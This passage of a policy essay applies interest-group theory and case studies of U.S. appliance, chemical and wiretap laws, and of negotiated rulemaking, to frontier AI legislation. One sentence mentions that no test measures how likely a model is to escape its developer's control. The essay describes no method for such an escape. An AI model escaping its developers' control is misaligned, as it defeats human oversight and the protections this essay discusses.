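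Size can also help. *Paradox of Group Size* (Oliver, 2014) points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that Black Americans and women have built much larger movements in the United States than small groups have. A movement needs some minimum number of committed people, and a big population is more likely to contain them. This seems right to me, but some groups have a problem that size cannot solve. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organize because they do not know who they are.

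The same chapter counts 13,776 organized interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives. Corporations, trade associations and professional bodies together made up 52 percent, and public interest groups made up 4 percent. The count gives some idea of who can usually send someone to a meeting, though it does not measure influence.

### What organized industries want

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries use this advantage to obtain regulation that mainly serves their interests: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry." An industry may want subsidies, but it would have to share them with every new company they attracted, so it will often prefer rules that keep new companies out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new major carrier since its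 creation in 1938.

Stigler's trucking example shows how specific such rules can be. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, he found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, and where the roads were better. The first two findings fit a contest among organized interests, while the third also fits a government that wanted to protect its roads.

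Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they have to choose representatives who will decide hundreds of questions at once. Laws therefore reflect strong preferences and mostly ignore weak ones. Studying an oil quota that costs each household a little isn't worth a voter's time, but the oil companies will work hard to replace a legislator who opposes it.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. People now associate the article with regulatory capture, but it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their retrospective, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

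Stigler did describe some limits. Small firms have votes, so their share of the benefits from regulation is larger than their share of the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Politics also gives a say to powerful outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railroad line.

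### When diffuse interests win

In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students into government agencies to test capture theory and similar ideas, which he thought were misguided (Contemporary Thinkers describes the project on its page for the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation*). Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a set of course slides, sets out the four cases:

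| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Client politics (rivers and harbors projects) |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's theory fits client politics best. Congress has also passed many laws through entrepreneurial politics, and pollution control is the best-known example. But if Olson is right, such laws should hardly ever pass, because their opponents are organized and their beneficiaries are not.

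*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist R. Shep Melnick, explains how that happened. In 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie was the leading candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination and had made air pollution his issue. President Nixon tried to get ahead of him by proposing binding national standards for air quality. Muskie, whom public interest groups were also criticizing, responded with a tougher bill that required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars and set a 1975 deadline for meeting the air standards. Each man was trying to win voters by outdoing the other, and the car makers had no comparable way to win them.

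Most of those voters were not paying close attention. Melnick borrows the term "inattentive publics" for people who care about an issue but do not follow it, and who may become angry if somebody tells them what their representative did. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told them by labeling votes as for or against consumers. After he roused the public a few times, the label alone worried some legislators. Environmental groups copied him with a "Dirty Dozen" list of the members of Congress with the worst records.

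These groups also survived, which is hard to explain with Olson's theory. Foundations funded some of them at first, and courts later awarded them legal fees, but the groups relied mostly on small donations from people who believed in the cause. The Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 550,000 a decade later. One of its staff explained how it competed with highly paid industry lobbyists: "they're mercenaries and we're true believers."

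I think this is a serious problem for the claim that organized industries always win, but less of one for the claim that bargains neglect absent people, because the environmentalists won many of their victories outside any bargain, in elections, newspapers and courts. Greg Wetstone of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that they won when the media paid attention and lost when the issues were highly technical or settled in a back room. Stakeholder bargains are often both highly technical and settled in private. The quiet talks that Leicht recommends for AI would give up most of the advantage of publicity, although he might reply that voters are not asking about catastrophic risk anyway.

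### Baptists, bootleggers and India's data law

Moral advocates often have commercial allies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle describes joining a federal office in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that a few were afraid he would get rid of them.

His name for the resulting coalition comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a respectable public purpose. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make money when their legal competitors have to close.

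Such a coalition can get a law passed but also distort it. In 1977, environmentalists joined eastern coal producers and miners to support a rule that power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. The rule protected dirty eastern coal from competition with cleaner western coal. According to research that Melnick cites, it was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. He adds that bootleggers are usually the junior partners, since they seldom start such a policy and cannot sustain it without the moral advocates. So besides showing that a company profited from a law, one also has to ask whether the law would have passed without that company and whether its text would have been different.

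India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is a compromise that no single industry controlled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) compares the act with what five interests had wanted. The central government did best, with broad exemptions for itself and the power to appoint the board that enforces the law. Large technology firms got a short statute with capped penalties and no right for users to move their data elsewhere, but the act omitted a legal basis they wanted for processing data. Start-ups got a delay but much the same rules as everyone else. Civil society groups got rules on consent but not the independent regulator they had sought. Ordinary people got formal rights that may or may not help them.

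The book concludes that the interests that could organize most easily set the terms, as Olson would predict, but that this was not capture in Stigler's pure sense. I only half agree with this judgment. The biggest winner was the government, which did not have to organize anyone because it was already writing the law. Olson's theory better explains the gap between the technology firms and the public.

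### What could change the result

Negotiators can care about more than their own interests. In the worked example, suppose industry also values precaution, at v per unit. The deal then includes precaution when w + v exceeds its cost of 1, so moderate concern on both sides can be enough. This could matter for frontier AI, because AI executives and safety advocates may both want to prevent an engineered pandemic. Olson admitted that his theory was not much use for charities and religious groups. In a footnote about utopian movements, he also allowed that a benefit of incalculable size could make it rational for one member of a large group to contribute. The prospect of preventing a catastrophe might motivate people in the same way.

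But a group that cares about absent people may still represent them badly. Melnick thinks that environmental organizations are rarely greedy but do seek power, and that relying on donations pushes them toward apocalyptic messages. These groups may press hardest for whatever alarms their donors most.

Legislators can also speak for people who have no negotiator. Ashcroft did this for internet users when he insisted on the counter-notice in 1998. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues that politicians will protect an unorganized public if they expect it to become angry and vote accordingly. This only works if voters can connect a harm to something their representative did, which is fairly easy for a vote against clean air but much harder for one clause in a long technical bill about an accident that may never happen.

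A disaster can quickly change the outside options. If Congress becomes ready to pass a severe law, industry might expect to lose 10 without a deal instead of 6. The arithmetic of the example still applies. If the disaster was a wave of fraud, the new law will be stricter on fraud, but precaution against the other risk will increase only if the disaster also makes someone in the negotiation care about that risk.

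Public anger does not give people a negotiator, either. The Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011 grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, but the protesters never agreed on a program and, according to the Princeton chapter, left no trace on policy. Congress had already responded to the crisis in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank reforms, which were meant to make banks safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's point that the rules were expensive to follow and drove many smaller banks out of business.

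## What happened when technology bargains dealt with safety, security or performance?

Bargains over safety, security and performance are a closer comparison for frontier AI law than copyright bargains, which mostly divided money among people with something to sell. A frontier AI law would have to make companies protect people outside the industry. Three American statutes of this kind dealt with household appliances (1987), wiretaps (1994) and toxic chemicals (2016). All three put binding duties on companies, but some worked much better than others.

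### Appliances

In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for thirteen kinds of appliance and let the department's decisions override state standards. The Reagan administration opposed such standards on principle and decided that most of these appliances did not need them. Hodges explains in *Appliances, Lighting, Computers, Data Centers, and Computer Servers* (2011) that even these "no-standard standards" displaced state rules.

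The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the department. In 1983 it also asked California's energy commission for new standards on refrigerators and central air conditioners, and California adopted strict ones after a year of hearings. By 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York also had standards for at least one product. A federal appeals court had struck down the no-standard standards, which ended the preemption that came with them. Manufacturers faced a growing number of state rules, while NRDC faced years of further rulemaking by a department that did not want to regulate.

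The appliance industry offered to negotiate. *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Nadel and Goldstein, 1996) describes the talks from the environmental side, because Nadel and Goldstein worked for two of the groups involved. NRDC negotiated alongside state energy offices, consumer organizations and the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research group. Manufacturers, utilities, retailers and home builders also took part. One manufacturer, Carrier, already supported standards because it had found efficient air conditioners hard to sell in places without them.

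The parties agreed in mid-1986 to write the efficiency levels into the statute, and the department would consider raising them at scheduled reviews until 2007. In return, manufacturers got stronger preemption of state standards. A state that wanted its own standard would have to show "unusual and compelling" local energy interests, and the department would have to find that the rule did not significantly burden national manufacturing or sales. Congress passed the bill in less than three months. President Reagan vetoed it that autumn but signed a second version in the spring of 1987.

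It helped that efficiency is easy to measure. Although the two sides distrusted each other, they did not have to rely on each other's good intentions, because a federal test determines how much energy a refrigerator uses and whether it meets the limit.

### What the standards saved

The average new refrigerator used 1,726 kilowatt-hours a year in 1972 and 653 in 1994. The first federal limits took effect only in 1990, so state standards, electricity prices and utility rebates must explain the drop before then. But Nadel and Goldstein found that the largest improvements came around the time new standards took effect, and efficiency barely improved in the years after the early 1990s standards.

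The best figures for all products together come from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *Energy and economic impacts of U.S. federal energy and water conservation standards*, Neill, Mallet Dias and Meyers (2025) estimate that federal standards saved 6.0 quadrillion British thermal units in 2024, or about 6.5 percent of national energy use. The average household saved $576 in operating costs that year. Over the full life of the standards, the estimated savings are nearly four times the extra amount buyers paid for their appliances, at a 3 percent discount rate.

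These modeled estimates include standards from several later laws and depend on what would have happened without federal standards. Neill and colleagues note that it is especially hard to know which policies states would have adopted. This makes the bargain itself hard to judge, because preemption stopped states from trying those policies. Klass (2019) argues that preemption still blocks innovative state standards, even though states and cities have led on efficient buildings.

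By reducing electricity use, the standards also cut carbon dioxide emissions by an estimated 270 million metric tons in 2024. This helped people at risk from climate change, even though they had no negotiator in 1986. The 1998 copyright safe harbor similarly helped internet companies that did not exist yet.

### Disputes over updating

The 1987 deal led to others. Congress enacted negotiated standards for fluorescent lamp ballasts in 1988, and for motors, lamps and plumbing in 1992. According to ACEEE's *Appliance Standards in the 2007 Bill* (2007), states typically acted first, and then manufacturers and efficiency advocates negotiated a national standard to recommend to Congress.

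Manufacturers' willingness to cooperate depended on their alternatives. In 1992 refrigerator makers offered to negotiate the next standard with advocates, and two years later the two sides sent the department a joint recommendation. But in 1994 the department proposed standards for eight other products, some very controversial, and opponents of regulation won control of Congress that November. Manufacturers tried to get the new Congress to disable the program. Congress then barred new standards for the rest of the 1996 fiscal year, and every review under the 1987 law fell behind schedule, some by as much as five years. States and conservation groups eventually sued over the missed deadlines, and the department agreed to a new timetable.

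In 2001, the Bush administration tried to lower the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners to 12, soon after the Clinton administration had raised it from 10 to 13. A federal appeals court held that the law's clause against weakening standards prohibited this, even though manufacturers did not yet have to meet the higher standard. The industry dropped its own lawsuit, and the rating of 13 took effect in 2006.

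In 2007 Congress made negotiated efficiency standards easier to adopt. If people who are "fairly representative of relevant points of view" jointly recommend a standard, the Department of Energy can issue it without the usual advance notice and comment. The department used this process for stoves in 2024, after industry groups and efficiency advocates signed a joint statement. On August 11, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the department should have withdrawn the standard. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (2026) that the department appeared to have deliberately excluded states it knew would object, although the statute names states as a relevant viewpoint. California, Massachusetts and New York supported the standard, but only in comments filed after the joint statement. The court also faulted the department for ignoring evidence that the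 power supplies it required might fail more often. Farah (2026) reports in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* that the Biden administration expected the standard to save consumers $1.6 billion over three decades.

The Trump administration wants to change how the Department of Energy sets all future appliance standards. The department's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents the proposal as a way to protect consumer choice and lower prices. Walton reports in *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements* (2026) that a consumer advocate called it an "obstacle course of restrictions". Walton also reports, in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (2026), that manufacturers liked the idea of a more predictable process but did not want it to apply to standards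 already in final form. They may have already invested in meeting those standards, in which case weaker ones would mostly help competitors who had not.

### Vehicle emissions

Car makers had come to accept federal emission standards in the 1960s in much the same way. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could tolerate two standards, California's and everyone else's, but not more.

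State pressure better explains why the companies wanted a federal standard than how strict that standard became. The 1965 law let the executive branch write the rules, and the strictest limits came only in 1970, out of the contest between Nixon and Muskie. California's special status was also less secure than it looked, since Congress and President Trump revoked federal permission for several of the state's vehicle rules in June 2025.

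### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over industrial chemicals but made that authority very hard to use. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which is difficult without tests, and then complete a long rulemaking. Senator Tom Udall said in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2016) that companies introduced about 750 new chemicals a year without any real review. The EPA had no duty to review chemicals already on the market, and it had to weigh the cost of regulation when judging whether a chemical was safe. In 1991 a court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos.

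This meant chemical companies could do well without a deal, and they opposed the reform bills that Democrats introduced from 2005 onward. Their position began to change in 2009. Denison (2016), in *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal*, attributes this to years of campaigns that persuaded states and businesses to restrict particular chemicals. Denison took part in the negotiations for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which supported the final law. He says companies also hoped that a stronger federal system would restore public confidence in their products. The law firm K&L Gates, in *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016), emphasizes that companies wanted uniform national rules.

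Legislators played a larger part here than in the appliance deal. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat and longtime advocate of reform, began talks in 2011 with Senator David Vitter, a Republican ally of the chemical industry. In April 2013 they had a small group of staff and experts meet to finish a bill. Lautenberg died less than two weeks after they introduced it, and Udall took his place. When the Senate approved the final version in June 2016, Vitter thanked by name six people from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association.

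Preemption divided the environmental and health groups. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) listed the National Wildlife Federation, the March of Dimes and some unions among the bill's supporters. The Environmental Working Group had fought earlier versions, and several state attorneys general also objected to losing authority. Senator Barbara Boxer of California said she had used every tool she had to stop the bill until it improved. She would have preferred a federal floor but could not get one.

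Boxer did get several exceptions. States can keep restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016. They can also regulate a chemical until the EPA takes it up, and can apply for waivers afterwards. For the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated, states remained free to act until it issued a final rule. Boxer said she could not have negotiated these improvements without a coalition of 450 organizations that had resisted pressure to give way. So the groups that stayed critical probably improved a deal that more accommodating groups had helped make possible. If the same is true of AI, safety organizations may lose something if they agree to mute their objections, as Leicht recommends.

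The resulting Lautenberg Act requires the EPA to review existing chemicals, starting with the most worrying, and to decide whether each new chemical is safe before it goes on sale. The EPA must judge risk without considering cost, must consider vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women, and must regulate any unreasonable risk it finds. The act also makes it easier for the EPA to order tests, and companies together pay up to $25 million a year in fees toward the program. The act made asbestos a priority for review but did not ban it.

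The chemicals law also handles federal inaction better than the old appliance law, which let the Department of Energy refuse to regulate in the early 1980s and still block the states. Under the Lautenberg Act, a state generally keeps its authority if the EPA never takes up a chemical. But once the EPA formally finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states cannot restrict it for reasons the EPA considered.

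### The EPA's record since 2016

Boxer predicted that the law would be only as good as the EPA, and she was largely right. The EPA finished most of its first ten evaluations late. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the agency also usually missed its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals. But in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that companies still imported, and most uses of the solvent methylene chloride. It had done nothing comparable in decades under the old law.

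In September 2025 the EPA proposed to judge the risk of each use of a chemical separately, instead of making one finding for the whole chemical. A finding that a particular use was safe could then stop states from restricting that use. By the summer of 2026, the Senate was considering a wider overhaul of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) summarizes an appeal against it by more than thirty scientists, health professionals and advocates.

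The fees were set to expire after about ten years, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. In September 2026, Congress extended them in a temporary spending bill (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). A month earlier, the Senate had rejected a Democratic attempt to block another delay to a rule requiring manufacturers to report on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". Susan Collins was the only Republican to support it (Borst, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, 2026). Congress had added that reporting duty in 2019, outside the original bargain.

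### Wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can wiretap them. The FBI wanted this because digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder. The FBI's first draft, in 1992, covered a much wider range of communications, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it. Telephone companies, computer companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked together to oppose it.

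State law played almost no part in the bargaining. Companies already had to help the police carry out wiretaps, but no one could require them to design equipment to make wiretaps possible. They became more willing to negotiate in 1994, when the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, lobbied hard for a law, and Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards started drafting one. Jerry Berman, policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, helped negotiate the text because he expected Congress to pass a worse law otherwise. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the bill throughout.

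The companies won the right to write the technical standards themselves, and any company that followed the standards got a safe harbor. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. EFF won an exemption for "information services" such as email, better legal protection for records of online activity, and a ban on the FBI dictating network designs. A court can fine a company that does not comply up to $10,000 a day.

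EFF's exemption proved weaker than the group expected because others later read the text differently. The songwriters who expected to recover their royalties had the same problem. In 2005, at the request of the FBI and other agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet calls that connect to the telephone network. A divided appeals court upheld the decision the following year.

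### The warnings and Salt Typhoon

The negotiators argued mostly about what the police should be able to do, and much less about who else might use the same equipment. The General Services Administration, which bought telephone services for the federal government, had warned in a 1992 internal memo that the FBI's plan would make it easier for criminals, foreign spies and hackers to break into the network. CALEA's one short section on the subject requires lawful authorization and action by an employee for any interception on a company's premises, but it includes no test of whether the system is secure.

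In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Steven Bellovin, Whitfield Diffie, Susan Landau and other security experts warned in 2006 that applying CALEA to internet calls would create serious security risks in the United States.

Hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, later broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they may have had access for months to the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave a more limited account in a joint statement on November 13. They said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics,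 and copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

That statement confirms that the hackers obtained sensitive surveillance information, but not that they entered through the interception systems. They could have stolen call records even if the networks had no such systems. The critics were right that spies would want this information, but the statement does not establish that CALEA made the intrusion possible.

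In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA's security section obliges carriers to protect their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November, under new leadership, citing the carriers' voluntary improvements. Thirty-one years after the bargain, it was still unclear how much security the law required. Telephone users had a strong interest in network security, but the FBI wanted access, the carriers wanted to limit their costs, and EFF worried mainly about the government.

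### Which conditions went with binding duties?

The four cases differ on three conditions that might help explain their results:

| | Credible state threat | Measurable standard | Expert public-interest negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appliances** | Strong | Yes, energy use in a federal test | Yes, NRDC and ACEEE |
| **Vehicle emissions** | Growing | Yes, pollution from the exhaust | Mainly state officials |
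| **Chemicals** | Moderate, with pressure from customers | Partly, since risk requires judgment | Yes, though the groups were divided |
| **Wiretaps** | None | Yes for police access, no for security | Yes on privacy, less on security |

The appliance law met all three conditions and has the best record. CALEA shows that a state threat is not necessary, because a determined federal agency can also pressure an industry. It also suggests that a measurable standard improves only what it measures. Police could check whether a wiretap worked, and they complained when it did not, but nobody had a comparable way to check security.

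In 2010 Senator Jeff Bingaman introduced a bill with efficiency standards that appliance makers and efficiency advocates had already negotiated, but it died at the end of that Congress. The bill had measurable standards and expert negotiators, but federal law already preempted state rules for many of the products, so manufacturers had less to fear from new ones. The difficulty of passing any energy bill that year may explain the failure equally well. Three chosen statutes and a few comparisons can only suggest which conditions matter.

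State regulation is a real threat to frontier AI developers, but a weaker one than it was to appliance manufacturers. California's 1984 refrigerator standards required more efficiency than manufacturers were willing to accept. The AI laws that states have passed are similar to one another and fairly light, so developers have less reason to make concessions in exchange for relief from state law.

A measurable standard is the hardest condition to meet. Tests can measure a refrigerator's energy use, but no accepted test measures how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon or to escape its developer's control. The chemicals law is therefore a closer precedent than the appliance law. It relies on an agency that can order tests, has deadlines, and must act when it finds an unreasonable risk. An AI law could take a similar approach, but it would also depend on the agency's budget and leadership.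 A legislature can more easily check whether developers meet simpler duties, such as letting an outside evaluator test a model before release. CALEA is a reason for such a law to specify how developers must secure any special access it requires.

AI safety organizations have technical experts who could negotiate, but NRDC also had leverage in the 1986 talks. Its lawsuit had helped remove federal preemption, and its petition had led to California's standards, so manufacturers had good reason to think it could make their position worse. AI safety groups have no federal safety statute to enforce in court, and a preemption deal would take away their influence in the states. If they accept such a deal, they will need something to replace that influence. One possibility, used in the appliance and chemicals laws, is deadlines that outside groups can enforce in court when the agency misses them.

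## Do formal consensus procedures deliver what their supporters promise?

Three statutes can't show how much difference bargaining makes, because nobody knows what Congress would have enacted without it. Federal regulations offer a better test. Since 1983, a few agencies have written some regulations by consensus with the affected groups, a procedure called negotiated rulemaking, and thousands of others in the ordinary way, so researchers can compare the two.

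An agency normally drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, revises it and issues it. Anyone the rule harms can usually ask a court to review it. By the early 1980s, critics thought this process had become slow and hostile, with groups taking extreme positions and giving agencies too much irrelevant evidence. In *Negotiating Regulations* (1982), the Washington attorney Philip Harter proposed that the affected groups and the agency draft the rule together before the agency published anything.

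Negotiators have to decide what matters most to them and trade away the rest, while groups that send in comments have little reason to concede anything. Harter expected negotiation to produce better rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advised agencies on procedure, endorsed the idea within months in *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982), although Harter recalled in *Negotiated Rulemaking* (1987) that he had thought no one would take it seriously.

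Harter thought negotiation would fail where a rule affected so many industries that a few people could not represent them, or where the dispute was about fundamental values. He thought it worked best under a deadline.

Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996. Its sponsors talked mostly about lawsuits. Representative Don Pease told a hearing that roughly 80 percent of the EPA's regulations ended up in court.

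### How a committee works

Before negotiating a rule, an agency must consider whether the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of interests, and whether their representatives are likely to bargain in good faith and agree within a fixed time. It then publishes a notice that lists those interests and proposes people to represent them. Anyone left out has 30 days to apply for a seat. The negotiating committee normally has at most 25 members, including the agency's own staff, and it meets in public.

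Consensus means that all members agree, unless they unanimously choose a looser test, so each member starts with a veto. If they reach consensus, the agency is expected to publish their text as its proposal and take public comments on it. Courts give the final rule no extra deference for having been negotiated, but the act bars lawsuits over the agency's choice of committee members.

### Time and lawsuits

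The main study of whether formal consensus procedures work is Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997). He found 67 negotiations that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13 and not yet finished 19. The other 35 had produced final rules, which made up less than a tenth of one percent of all federal rules since 1983.

Twelve of the 35 came from the EPA, and Coglianese compared these with the agency's other significant rules. He used Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong's earlier study of about 150 EPA rules to compare how long the rules took, and court records on 220 rules about air pollution and hazardous waste to compare lawsuits.

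| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time to finish** | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| **Median time to finish** | 777 days | 872 days |
| **Challenged in court** | 6 of 12 (50%) | 77 of 220 (35%) |
| **Challenged, major rules only** | 3 of 4 (75%) | 57% |
| **Challenged, other significant rules** | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 30% |

Negotiation seems to save about three months, but that estimate compares durations measured from different starting points. Coglianese counted from the day the EPA announced a negotiation, while Kerwin and Furlong used internal files that also covered earlier preparation. For the four negotiated rules in both studies, his method gave an average more than four months shorter than theirs. When he added three unfinished negotiations, as if they had ended in December 1996, his overall average for negotiated rules rose to 1,129 days. Kerwin and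 Furlong reported a saving of eleven months, but they based it on only the four shared rules, and the other eight negotiated rules took roughly twice as long.

No study supported the 80 percent figure that Pease gave Congress. Coglianese traced it to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, who had run the EPA, and to a rough guess by the agency's staff. The true rate for all EPA rules from 1987 through 1991 was about 26 percent.

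Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had the same 35 percent chance of a challenge as the comparison rules, six or more challenges would still occur by luck about one time in five. A Clinton administration review claimed that negotiation cut the rate to 20 percent. If that were the true rate, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty. So the data are fairly good evidence against the large reduction supporters claimed, but they can't rule out a small benefit.

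Agencies did not choose which rules to negotiate at random, either. The EPA reserved negotiation for what one of its reports called "second-tier" rules, and used the ordinary procedure for national air quality standards and its main hazardous waste rules. This selection should have made the negotiated rules look better, since they were probably easier to settle.

### Who sued

Some of the groups that challenged negotiated rules in court had helped negotiate them. In 1991 the EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner gasoline with oil companies, car makers, ethanol producers and environmental groups, and one trade report called the result "nearly litigation-proof". The American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part, went to court within ten days of the final rule's publication. It objected to the EPA's plan to publish information about individual refiners.

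The gasoline rule affected some companies that nobody on the committee represented. It made tanker-truck companies liable if the fuel they carried failed to meet the new standards. A trade association for about 200 of these companies sued as well, and in 1995 the EPA agreed to revise the rule.

In another negotiation, over the coatings used on wooden furniture, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals. The parties agreed to list several chemicals as "of potential concern". The coatings industry was not using any of them, so it probably gave up little by agreeing. Three chemical trade associations that had not taken part in the negotiations then challenged the list.

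Nash's model would predict this, since negotiators can easily agree on terms that burden somebody else. But the absent parties in these cases were organized industries with lawyers. The court records are much less likely to show harm to people who could not afford to sue.

Coglianese thinks negotiation also gives people new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat, what the agreement means and whether the agency has kept to it. After the gasoline talks, the oil industry felt betrayed when the EPA issued a separate rule that favored ethanol. Without an agreement, the companies would still have disliked the ethanol rule, but they could not have accused the EPA of breaking a deal.

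### Harter's objections

Harter called Coglianese's analysis "fundamentally flawed". According to Coglianese, Harter complained that using publication dates makes negotiations look too long, because some agencies had proposed a rule in the ordinary way before they decided to negotiate it. Coglianese answered that he counted time only from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate.

Harter had a better point about a rule on leaks from chemical equipment. The negotiators had already finished when Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990. The EPA then made their agreement part of a much larger rule that it did not issue until 1994, which was hardly the negotiators' fault. Coglianese accepted this but noted that new laws delay ordinary rules too. He also recalculated the average for major air pollution rules as if the EPA had finished this one in July 1990. The negotiated rules still took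 longer, at 763 days against 648, though this compares three rules with four, and one rule is in both groups.

Harter also objected that lawsuits differ, and the court records partly support him. One oil company's petition only led the EPA to correct an error. A water utilities' association filed a petition before a 45-day deadline, then withdrew it after several months of talks. A simple count gives these petitions the same weight as a full challenge to a rule. But challenges to ordinary rules often end without a judge's decision too. Judges decided only 29 percent of the EPA cases filed between 1979 and 1990 in the main federal appeals court for such disputes.

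Finally, Harter argued that none of this mattered much because negotiated rules were better. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied that Harter had no credible evidence for this. Harter's objections make the comparison less precise, but they don't support the claims of large savings that Congress heard in 1990.

### What the participants thought

The best evidence on the quality of the rules comes from the people who negotiated them. Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rulemakings and about 50 participants in six ordinary ones. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) consider the results a strong case for using negotiation more often, though Langbein was interpreting her own research.

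People who had negotiated a rule were more satisfied than participants in ordinary rulemaking, said they had learned more, and thought the rule was better than what the EPA would otherwise have issued. They were more satisfied partly because the rule suited them, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. Nearly all of them also named something they disliked. In an early version of the results, 85 percent of participants in negotiated rules and 76 percent of participants in ordinary rules said the benefits of taking part at least equaled the costs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

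Negotiation took a lot of time and money. Participants spent about six times as much staff time on a negotiated rule as on an ordinary one. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and over $250,000 on consultants and lawyers. By comparison, challenging a major EPA rule in court typically cost an industry group $150,000 to $250,000. Environmental groups reported spending half of their available resources on a negotiation. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council spent 30 full days on a rule on wood stoves, and guessed that written comments would have taken him three days.

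Richer parties do not seem to have gained extra influence through negotiation. Participants in both kinds of rulemaking thought the EPA and big business had the most influence. They were slightly more likely to think environmental groups had too much influence in a negotiation than in an ordinary rulemaking. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation may allow some regulatory capture, but no more than the ordinary procedure does.

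These are the opinions of participants. Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. By that measure, the furniture rule could score well even if it treated the chemical companies unfairly. In the first round of interviews, 35 percent of participants said that at least one affected interest was missing, and 12 percent said they had needed to press the EPA to include them.

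The sample also leaves out the negotiation that went worst, which was over a rule protecting farmworkers from pesticides. The researchers dropped it because they had trouble locating the participants. One party had walked out of the talks, and the EPA took nearly seven years to finish the rule.

The finding about learning seems more solid, though Coglianese asks whether people need to seek consensus to learn from each other. An agency could hold equally intensive workshops and then decide for itself. Freeman and Langbein doubt that looser discussions would build the same trust. Neither side had evidence comparing the two approaches. Such evidence would be useful because workshops would avoid giving every participant a veto.

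### Is ordinary rulemaking any fairer?

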